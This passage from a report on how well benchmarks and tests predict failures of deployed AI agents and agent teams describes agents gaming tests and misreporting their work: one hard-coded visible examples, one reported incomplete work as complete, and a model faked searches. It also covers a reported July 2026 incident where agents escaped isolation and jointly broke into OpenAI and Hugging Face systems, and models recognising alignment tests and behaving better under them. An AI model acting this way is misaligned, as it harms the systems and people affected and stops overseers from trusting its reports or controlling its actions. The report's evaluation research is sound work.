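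The first gap is partly an artefact. When the agent failed a task five times out of five, bad luck was probably part of the reason, so we would expect it to do better on a second round with any customer. Luck explains the second gap less easily, because 60% was already near the agent's average over all the shop tasks. However, each group has only three tasks.

An average over all customers also hides which customers the agent serves badly. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group.

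The kinds of failure differed more than the overall rate. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. With people, the main source of failure was the customer, who might misunderstand the task or complete only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulation would work too much on how the agent carries out clear requests and too little on how it handles unclear ones.

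Neither study compared how several agents performed with human customers, so neither shows whether simulation ranks agents correctly. Yang and Shi's comparison gives some reason for doubt, since one of its results changed with the choice of simulated customer.

Another problem is the automatic score, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If the two figures use the same definition of success, about 68% of conversations satisfied the customer, close to the automatic score of 63.6%, but the two measures gave different results for almost half of the individual conversations. Customers can be wrong, because someone who can't see the database may not notice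 a wrong booking. But an agent trained or selected on the automatic score could score higher without customers noticing any difference.

### Agents built to fit visible examples

Developers increasingly ask one AI agent to build another and judge the result on a few examples. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested how far such trials can be trusted. In ten of their 25 tasks, a coding agent had to build a complete agent from a written description, for example one that translates scientific PDFs. It could test its work on two examples while building. The researchers then froze the new agent and ran it on six unseen cases, which covered parts of the description that the examples had left out. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100.

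Eleven of the 50 attempts scored at least 90 on the visible examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of the eleven had the two examples hard-coded.

The comparison is harsher than just changing the test questions, because Wang and colleagues designed the unseen cases to cover more of the description than the examples did, and selecting attempts with very high visible scores tends to exaggerate any drop. Five other tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing agent and could keep the version with the best visible score. That version gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. On PinchBench, one of the benchmarks used, a version that gained 59.4 points on visible cases lost 15.1 on unseen ones. It recognised keywords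 from the visible tasks and followed instructions written for those tasks.

Time limits don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues repeated the ten building tasks with a revised requirement and two and a half times as long for each case. No run reached the time limit, but the last visible score averaged 70.3, compared with 31.5 on unseen cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same task under the same conditions, so a developer who compared two coding agents on one attempt each could easily pick the worse one.

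Agents that scored zero on the unseen cases got almost the same marks for their code as the others, so reading the code helped little. Most failures in the building tasks were obvious because the program crashed or ran out of time, but some were silent. One coding agent extended a program that writes documentation, and the resulting program passed every basic check and reported its work as complete, but left four of five required sections empty. The unseen cases are still a benchmark, so 9.9 isn't a failure rate in use, but the experiment shows that a near-perfect score on two examples can be a poor guide to results on other cases.

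### When test results carried over

Benchmarks predict results better when the tasks change but the scoring stays the same. METR had estimated from its own test tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. On the 18 open-source tasks in the 2025 study, which took people 1.3 hours on average, the model passed the tests 38% of the time, with an interval from 19% to 57%. The forecast was reasonable but rough, and became misleading only when METR judged whether the code was ready to use instead of whether it passed the tests.

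Scores can also predict live results when the test covers the same decision that a company is about to make. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes for A/B tests, in which a company shows a changed version of its product to some users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. A separate language model graded the proposals. Its correctness grades correlated with the live results at 0.74, and about 88% of the time, a proposal that helped got a higher grade than one that did harm. This is the best evidence here that a controlled score can rank options for real use. But the grades ranked proposals for only one kind of decision, and the result doesn't show that they would rank different agents or products equally well.

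*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from another deployed product, an assistant that suggests code changes as programmers type. The assistant's developers compared benchmark scores with results from live experiments, each of which tested a candidate model against the one then in use. The correlations varied between benchmarks and between phases of the project, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. One benchmark seemed to track how often a model made suggestions, which is different from whether programmers wanted them.

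The two results are compatible. A candidate that reaches a live experiment is probably already close in quality to the model it would replace, so it is hard to tell which is better. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated game with unreliable information and changing rules. Qwen3 won at most 2% of its games at every board size, far behind the other four models. The ranking of those four changed with board size, but each played only 50 games per size, so chance could explain many of the changes.

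More precise scores would settle some of these close comparisons, and getting them needn't require a full run of the benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied the benchmark for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Choosing each question according to earlier answers made it possible to estimate the full score to within about one percentage point on average by running 38.5% of the questions. This makes it practical to retest an agent after every change, but the estimate predicts only the full benchmark score. To learn whether a one-point gain helps users, developers would still have to compare the two versions in deployment.

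## Agent teams in service

Companies run agent teams for real users but rarely publish how often those teams fail. Outsiders rely mainly on surveys, companies' accounts of their own systems, and investigations of incidents.

### Short runs and human checks

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the developers of 20 systems and analysed survey answers about 86 systems, all in regular or pilot use. Their figures cover single agents as well as teams. Of the surveyed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five, which limits how far errors can build up. In 16 of the 20 cases from the interviews, the developers fix the order of work in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies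 risks.

People also do much of the checking. Developers rely on human review for 74% of the systems, on a language model as judge for 52% and on fixed rules for 42%, and many combine these methods. Only 31 people answered this question, so 74% is 23 systems. In the interviews, every developer who used a model as judge also had people review some of the output.

The number of errors that reach users therefore depends heavily on the reviewers. If a system is wrong on 40% of tasks, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets through 4 wrong results per 100 tasks, while one who catches 75% lets through 10. Pan and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

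Most benchmarked teams worked under quite different conditions from deployed ones. In the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, hierarchical teams took 27.7 turns on average, no person intervened, and an automatic score determined whether they succeeded. Many deployed agents can only make suggestions. One writes bug reports for engineers and can't change the live system. A benchmark would count a wrong report as a failure, but an engineer who spots the mistake loses only some time. For a system like this, a benchmark's failure rate is a better guide to how much work reviewers will have than to how often users will be harmed.

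Redundancy also seems to be a minor reason for using several models. Half of the 20 systems combine models, and Pan and colleagues describe practical reasons for doing so. Developers send simple subtasks to a cheaper model, add a specialised model for speech or chemistry, or keep an old model running because a newer one breaks the system. So a model that ranks higher on public benchmarks can do worse in a system whose prompts and checks were written for its predecessor.

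Fifteen of the 20 systems had no benchmark of their own. Their developers relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. Building a test set can take months of collecting and labelling data, and some mistakes take time to detect. Errors by the insurance system, for example, show up later as financial losses or delays for patients. So for most of these systems, nobody has both a test score and a failure rate in use, and nobody can check whether one predicts the other.

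The survey probably overstates how common short, supervised runs are among all the agents that companies have tried. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks, and they left out systems that never reached users. Less constrained agents may have failed more often before reaching users. The data are from April to November 2025, when developers were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so developers may have loosened the step limits since.

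*Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a newer overview, adds examples but no failure rates. It reports that financial systems commonly have one component plan, another carry out the plan and a third verify the result. It also cites a report that the drug company Moderna has more than 750 agent applications. It recommends that agents cross-check each other and that a person be available as a fallback, much like the arrangements Pan and colleagues found.

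### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known list of how agent teams fail is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (records of a team's messages and actions) from seven frameworks for building teams, and they distinguish 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The table gives examples and the shares from an early version of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats those shares.

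| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The team ignores a requirement or repeats a finished step | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for missing information or ignores a colleague's message | 36.9% |
| Verification | The team stops too early or approves a wrong result | 21.3% |

These shares add up to 100%, so they show only how the failures divide. A team that fails on 2% of its tasks could have the same breakdown as one that fails on 80%. The breakdown also depends on which traces are counted, and it changed between versions of the study.

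The study's failure rates for agent teams need the same caution as any other benchmark results, though commercial websites sometimes quote them as failure rates in production. All the traces came from benchmark tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, and most of the runs used GPT-4o.

People also often quote the human annotators' agreement of 0.88. This is Cohen's kappa, which, like Goel and colleagues' κ, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It was measured on 15 traces, and a language model labelled most of the rest. The result is good evidence that experts can apply the common categories consistently, but weak evidence for the rare ones, because a kind of failure that occurs in 2% of traces would be missing from a random sample of 15 about three times out of four.

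A behavior labeled as a failure can also be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer agents and found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of the failed ones. Repeating steps seems to be a normal part of exploring a problem, so a developer who tried to remove the most frequent "failure" might gain nothing.

Two of the failures on Cemri and colleagues' list, repeated steps and a failure to stop, also occur in service. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented production incidents, including agents that ran in endless loops, retried without limit or used up their budgets. However, the catalogue comes from work on token budgets, so it can't show what share of all production failures are of this kind.

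Other faults don't appear in the agents' conversation. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes tests in which a framework for distributed teams had problems because the disk on its controlling machine was full. The tests also showed that a team may behave differently each time it runs, which makes causes hard to establish.

*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) describes labelled data on team failures as extremely scarce, but argues that any one fixed system tends to fail in a few recurring ways. If that is right, a company could forecast the kinds of failure in its system better from its own records than from a general list. Those records would still miss silent failures, such as the incomplete messages that went unnoticed in the fault-injection tests.

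### A research team that spends more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a hierarchical team of agents that answers users' research questions. A lead agent plans the work and creates several agents, which search different sources at the same time. The lead combines their findings and decides whether to search further. Another agent then matches claims to sources.

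According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic found that a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This must be a relative gain, so if the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%.

The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from doing more work, regardless of how the agents divide it. A team can still be a practical way to use that many tokens, because a single agent tends to become less accurate as its record of earlier work grows.

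A developer could have used public benchmarks to argue for this design or to argue that it wasn't worth the cost. In the scaling study, a hierarchical team improved on a single agent by 81% in financial analysis, where searching several sources at once also helps. On web research, which looks closer to Anthropic's product, the best team was flat and gained only 9%. The models and budgets differed, so neither result contradicts Anthropic's.

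Anthropic's engineers also ran simulations with the exact prompts and tools of the production system and watched the agents work step by step. Some agents kept working after they had found enough, and some wrote search queries that were far too long. These faults can waste money without making the answer wrong, so a test that scores only the final report could miss them. Anthropic's account doesn't include a failure rate for real users' questions or show whether the agent team's lead on the internal test persisted in deployment.

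### A shop with an AI manager

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic had a single Claude agent, Claudius, run a small shop for its staff, and the shop did badly. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set goals for Claudius and ruled on its requests.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. The manager also turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The manager was another Claude agent, so it may have shared Claudius's readiness to please customers. A supervisor that shares an agent's weakness is poor at catching the errors that weakness causes.

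The news site The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable in the second phase, but it is unclear how much the manager contributed. Anthropic had also switched to newer models, opened more locations and given Claudius better tools, such as payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the experiment can't show whether the team did better than a single agent would have with the same improvements.

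Some of the failures would be hard to foresee from a benchmark with well-defined tasks. While staff were choosing the manager's name, Claudius mistook the vote for an election and nearly made an employee chief executive before people intervened. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. Some of the difficulty came from customers who deliberately tried to trick it. As staff did this less often, Anthropic extended the test to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tried to trick it instead. A shop's results thus depend partly on how hard its customers try to exploit it, which would complicate any comparison between the two phases.

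Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, has since opened larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent runs each one, while other agents handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. To find a barista for a café, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and at a shop in San Francisco they are formally employees of Andon Labs. These hierarchical teams are in real use, but we can't tell how often they make mistakes just from knowing that they hire staff and sell goods.

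Another Anthropic experiment, Project Deal, comes closer to comparing a test with real use. Agents traded employees' belongings without consulting the owners during the sale. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but goods changed hands in only one. With enough repetitions, this design could show whether trial runs predict what happens in a market with real consequences. But one real run is too few to show that, and these agents bargained for different owners instead of working as a team.

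### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

Agent teams have also had a major success. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents' proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which means they do break down, and a computer checked every step.

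The checker is the reason why so many fallible agents could be useful. If each of n independent lines of work has a chance p of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each line has a 0.1% chance of finding the proof, at least one of 1,000 lines will find it 63% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 will find it more than 99% of the time. A majority vote among these lines would almost never select the proof, since nearly all of them would be wrong. With a checker, the failed attempts waste only computing time.

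This would not work with a less reliable checker. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, a checker that accepts every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones would accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. Checks on most office work are far weaker, as shown by the agents that caught only 61% of their own wrong solutions. Even for a proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement the computer checked is the one they meant to prove.

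The 10,000 agents probably amounted to far fewer than 10,000 independent attempts, because similar agents tend to try similar ideas and miss the same ones. It is also unclear how much they had to discover for themselves. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either way, the case is evidence that large numbers of agents can solve a hard problem when wrong answers are caught, but not that they would be equally reliable at work that nobody can check.

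### When most of the agents join in

The same arithmetic applies to harmful actions. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of taking one, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The danger is greater when agents influence one another, because the others may follow the first.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company's agents, without being told to, escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the break-in and adds that the company reported it to law enforcement.

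OpenAI had intended most of the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 got in touch with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that were in contact while it was under way, more than 90% quickly joined. Some agents refused, and a few objected to particular steps, but this didn't stop the rest. An attack can go ahead without the agents that decline, unlike a wrong answer in a majority vote, which needs the support of most members.

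Tieman and Markou, whose diversity measure predicts which models share wrong answers, cite the incident as a case of near-identical agents failing together. This is plausible, since one internal OpenAI model was behind most of the activity, though agents running a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents also had similar tasks and influenced each other. Over 90% of the tasks they discussed came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so many agents faced the same apparently impossible demand, and they adopted goals from each other's messages. Nobody has repeated the episode with a more varied group, so it doesn't show how much protection diversity would have given.

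The 90% is also not an estimate of how often agents in general would behave this way. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and at most a few percent joined the exchange. But the high figure suggests that an agent's behaviour alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour with other agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) supports this with experiments in which interaction magnified the biases of individual models, created new ones or reversed the models' preferences. The effects did not grow steadily with group size, so even a test with a small group may not predict what a large one will do.

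The incident happened in a test that lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation, and found that ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A rate measured in the original setup could therefore greatly overestimate the rate in ChatGPT, although that setup did expose a kind of failure its designers had not set out to test.

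## Tests built from real use, and the limits on rare failures

Developers can make tests much more like real use than most benchmarks are, but even a perfectly realistic test reveals only failures that are common enough to turn up in it. If a system fails on a share p of tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each test independently has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Passing 3,000 tests supports a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000, while a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 requires passing about 300,000. These claims hold only if the tests are representative of real tasks and the developer judges every result correctly.

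If two redundant components each pass the same 3,000 tests, the tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for the pair, the same as for each component. The pair fails only when both components fail on the same task, so multiplying their rates gives 1 in a million, a claim that would otherwise take three million tests. But the multiplication assumes that the components fail independently, which the tests haven't shown. If both components fail on the same 1 in 2,000 tasks, there is still a 22% chance that none of those tasks is among the 3,000 tests. The pair would then fail 500 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

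### The 1993 argument and the replies

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to systems such as flight controls, which may have to run for ten hours with no more than one chance in a billion of failing. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

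Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli imagined a system of three programs that run once a second and decide by vote. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the system has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to Butler and Finelli's rough upper limit of about 1%.

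Even a long test can fail to show that programs' failures aren't independent. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate of a three-program system by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm it for systems that need to be this reliable.

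The limit depends on the number of tasks, not on time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. Most office agents have far less demanding targets. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests. These are easy to run, but if a person needs five minutes to judge each result, the checking takes 2,500 hours.

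Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a broader version of the argument that also covered evidence from good engineering practice and from combining different kinds of evidence. They concluded that this evidence often fell short of the most demanding requirements by several orders of magnitude. A regulator could then accept limited confidence, refuse the system or openly set a less strict requirement.

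Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever proposing a fixed limit, though people often cite them as having set one of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that the main doubt would shift to whether the test equipment evaluates the results correctly. This doubt arises early for coding agents. Maintainers rejected more than half of the agents' code that had passed automatic tests, so even 300,000 passes on such tests wouldn't support a claim that only 1 solution in 100,000 is unacceptable.

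Some engineers reject the statistics altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute that software fails at random and that methods for predicting hardware breakdowns apply to it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples don't meet the conditions for using these methods. Butler and Finelli had already given what seems the best answer, which is that a program may be entirely predictable for any given input but still fail unpredictably because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Language models usually add a second source of chance by choosing their words partly at random. The critics' suspicion is justified when test inputs are nearly identical, because 1,000 such inputs provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

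Multiplying probabilities is valid for one kind of redundant system. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component backed up by one so simple that it may have no faults. Either can bring the system to a safe state. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a simple hard-wired system backs up a shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code. If the complex component fails on a share p of occasions, and q is the probability that the simple one has any fault, the system's failure probability is at most p × q, because whether the simple component is fault-free doesn't depend on which task comes up.

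With p at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. This averages over a 99% chance that the backup never fails and a 1% chance that it is faulty, in which case the system could fail as often as once in 1,000 tasks. The evidence for q has to come largely from the backup's simplicity and from formal proof, since no number of passed tests can show that a component is perfect. A second language model could hardly be perfect, but a short program that blocks payments above a fixed amount might be, at least at preventing overpayments.

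### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures may still include queries that can cause them, because a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that it refused once might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each query in a small test and uses the highest values to forecast the risk of harmful answers across many more queries.

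Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on a pattern from the statistics of extreme events. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability of harm tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million (natural logarithm −13.8) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (−9.2), the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 (−6.1) and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 (−4.1). In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

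They tried this on Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce one exact harmful sentence. That probability was usually tiny. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

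The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and counted those containing a key word, such as an ingredient. They were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

This method improves on counting failures, but the tests still need to be representative. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, and the deployment set was at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The method could also miss a danger that affects only one query in a million if nothing in the small test resembles that query.

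Jones and colleagues tested single models, but their measurement could also be useful for ensembles. When two models answer the same query separately, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities on that query, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. If those probabilities are 1% and 2%, the chance of a joint failure is 1 in 5,000. A developer could roughly estimate the two probabilities from several hundred answers from each model, whereas it would take about 5,000 pairs of answers to see one joint failure. Averaging the products over representative queries gives the pair's failure rate. This calculation doesn't work for agents that read each other's messages, because one agent's mistake can cause another's.

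### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with the rates after release. To make the forecasts, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they applied the same checks to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

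The forecasts for three releases were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual rate might be about 6 or 18. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others.

A stricter test compares the replayed conversations with a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the replayed conversations did better on 8 of these. That is partly because of how these kinds were selected, since a forecast of no change is bound to miss rates that changed.

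The method was better at predicting the direction of change. Among misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least that much, it was right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts was right in seven. OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts don't represent average use.

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This removed any difference in users' requests, but most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the surrounding software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users'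 requests therefore mattered less than differences between the test software and the real product. Such software differences could be a bigger problem for agent teams, which depend on more tools and message-passing software.

An agent's work is hard to replay because the agent needs replies from tools, and an unreleased agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools instead. At first, another model could pick out the simulated run 88% of the time. This fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitator had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The result is encouraging, but a plausible reply may still differ from the real tool's.

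Replaying the conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. Finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the method would find a rare one. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

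Outside researchers can't usually obtain a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44. The test correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing, so the old conversations were a poor basis for ranking models.

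### When a model recognises the test

A model is also less likely to recognise realistic tasks as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and never in ones it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured rate will be 1%. If it recognises all of them, the test will show no failures, and running more cases will only add false confidence.

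Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, separately, for signs that it was considering how its work would be overseen.

| | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
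|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently in tests. The second column is more worrying, because a model that suspects an alignment test may have a reason to behave better than usual. Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures.

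In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that the model behaves worse in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

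Training can make the problem worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that one set of test scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios used in its training. The share of responses in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. A company that trains a model on its own safety tests may therefore no longer be able to use them to predict how the model will behave in deployment.

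If every member of an ensemble behaves well because it recognises the test, the test will show no joint failures, even if the members would often misbehave together in deployment.

### Testing in a running system

Because no single test is enough, Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, recommend testing agent teams in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. An organisation might start with simulations, then study data from limited use, compare the agents with an existing process and have people try to make them fail. Agreement between different methods increases confidence, but less so if the methods share a weakness. For example, if the same language model plays the simulated customers, writes the attacks and judges the results, it may miss the same fault at every stage.

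Chaos engineering, a practice associated with the streaming company Netflix, means deliberately breaking parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working. Engineers might shut down a server during working hours, when they are there to respond. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, applied the idea in laboratory tests of agent teams. When they shut down agents at random, the MetaGPT team's success rate on one set of programming tasks fell from 70.5% to 7.4%. The success rate of their own system, which detects and replaces failed agents, fell only from 75.3% to 71.1%.

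Random shutdowns mainly test protection against independent breakdowns. All of Lee and colleagues' agents ran on the same model, so a replacement would probably share any misunderstanding that had made the first agent fail. To look for shared causes of failure, engineers have to remove or corrupt something that several agents use, such as a database or a model provider's service. In a live system, this can reveal an unnoticed dependency, such as two agents from different companies relying on the same search engine. Some users may get worse service during the experiment, and engineers must be ready to stop it. Such experiments are too dangerous where an agent's mistake can't be undone, for example when it sends money.

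Shadow running avoids most of this risk. The new system receives copies of real requests, including ambiguous ones that may mislead every model in the same way, but nobody acts on its answers. This requires extra computing and, above all, checking. If a panel gives a unanimous wrong answer to 10 of 100,000 requests, disagreement within the panel won't reveal these errors, and a reviewer who checks 1,000 answers at random has only about a 10% chance of finding one. Comparing the panel's answers with those of the existing process helps if that process has different weaknesses. An agent running in shadow also can't take real actions, so its developers need simulated tools, which bring the problems that OpenAI encountered.

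In a staged release, the company gives the system to a small share of users and expands access if the results are good. This exposes the system to real tools and to people who respond to what it does. If a service handles a million tasks a day, a first stage with 1% of them takes 30 days to reach 300,000 tasks. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about three tasks would fail in that time, while a full release would produce about three failures in a little over seven hours. The small stage gives the company time to notice and respond, but it delays the full release by a month and still causes some real failures. The company may also miss silent failures unless someone checks a sample of apparently successful tasks.

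Those 300,000 tasks may also be weaker evidence than the 3/n rule implies if they all come from the same month. A change in tax law or an update to a shared model could cause thousands of failures at once but might not happen during the trial. Adding users wouldn't help, because they would all use the system under the same conditions. The company would have to run the trial longer or introduce such changes on purpose.

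If only a few agents can reach each other in the first stage, that stage could also miss group behaviour like that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, no matter how many tasks the agents complete.
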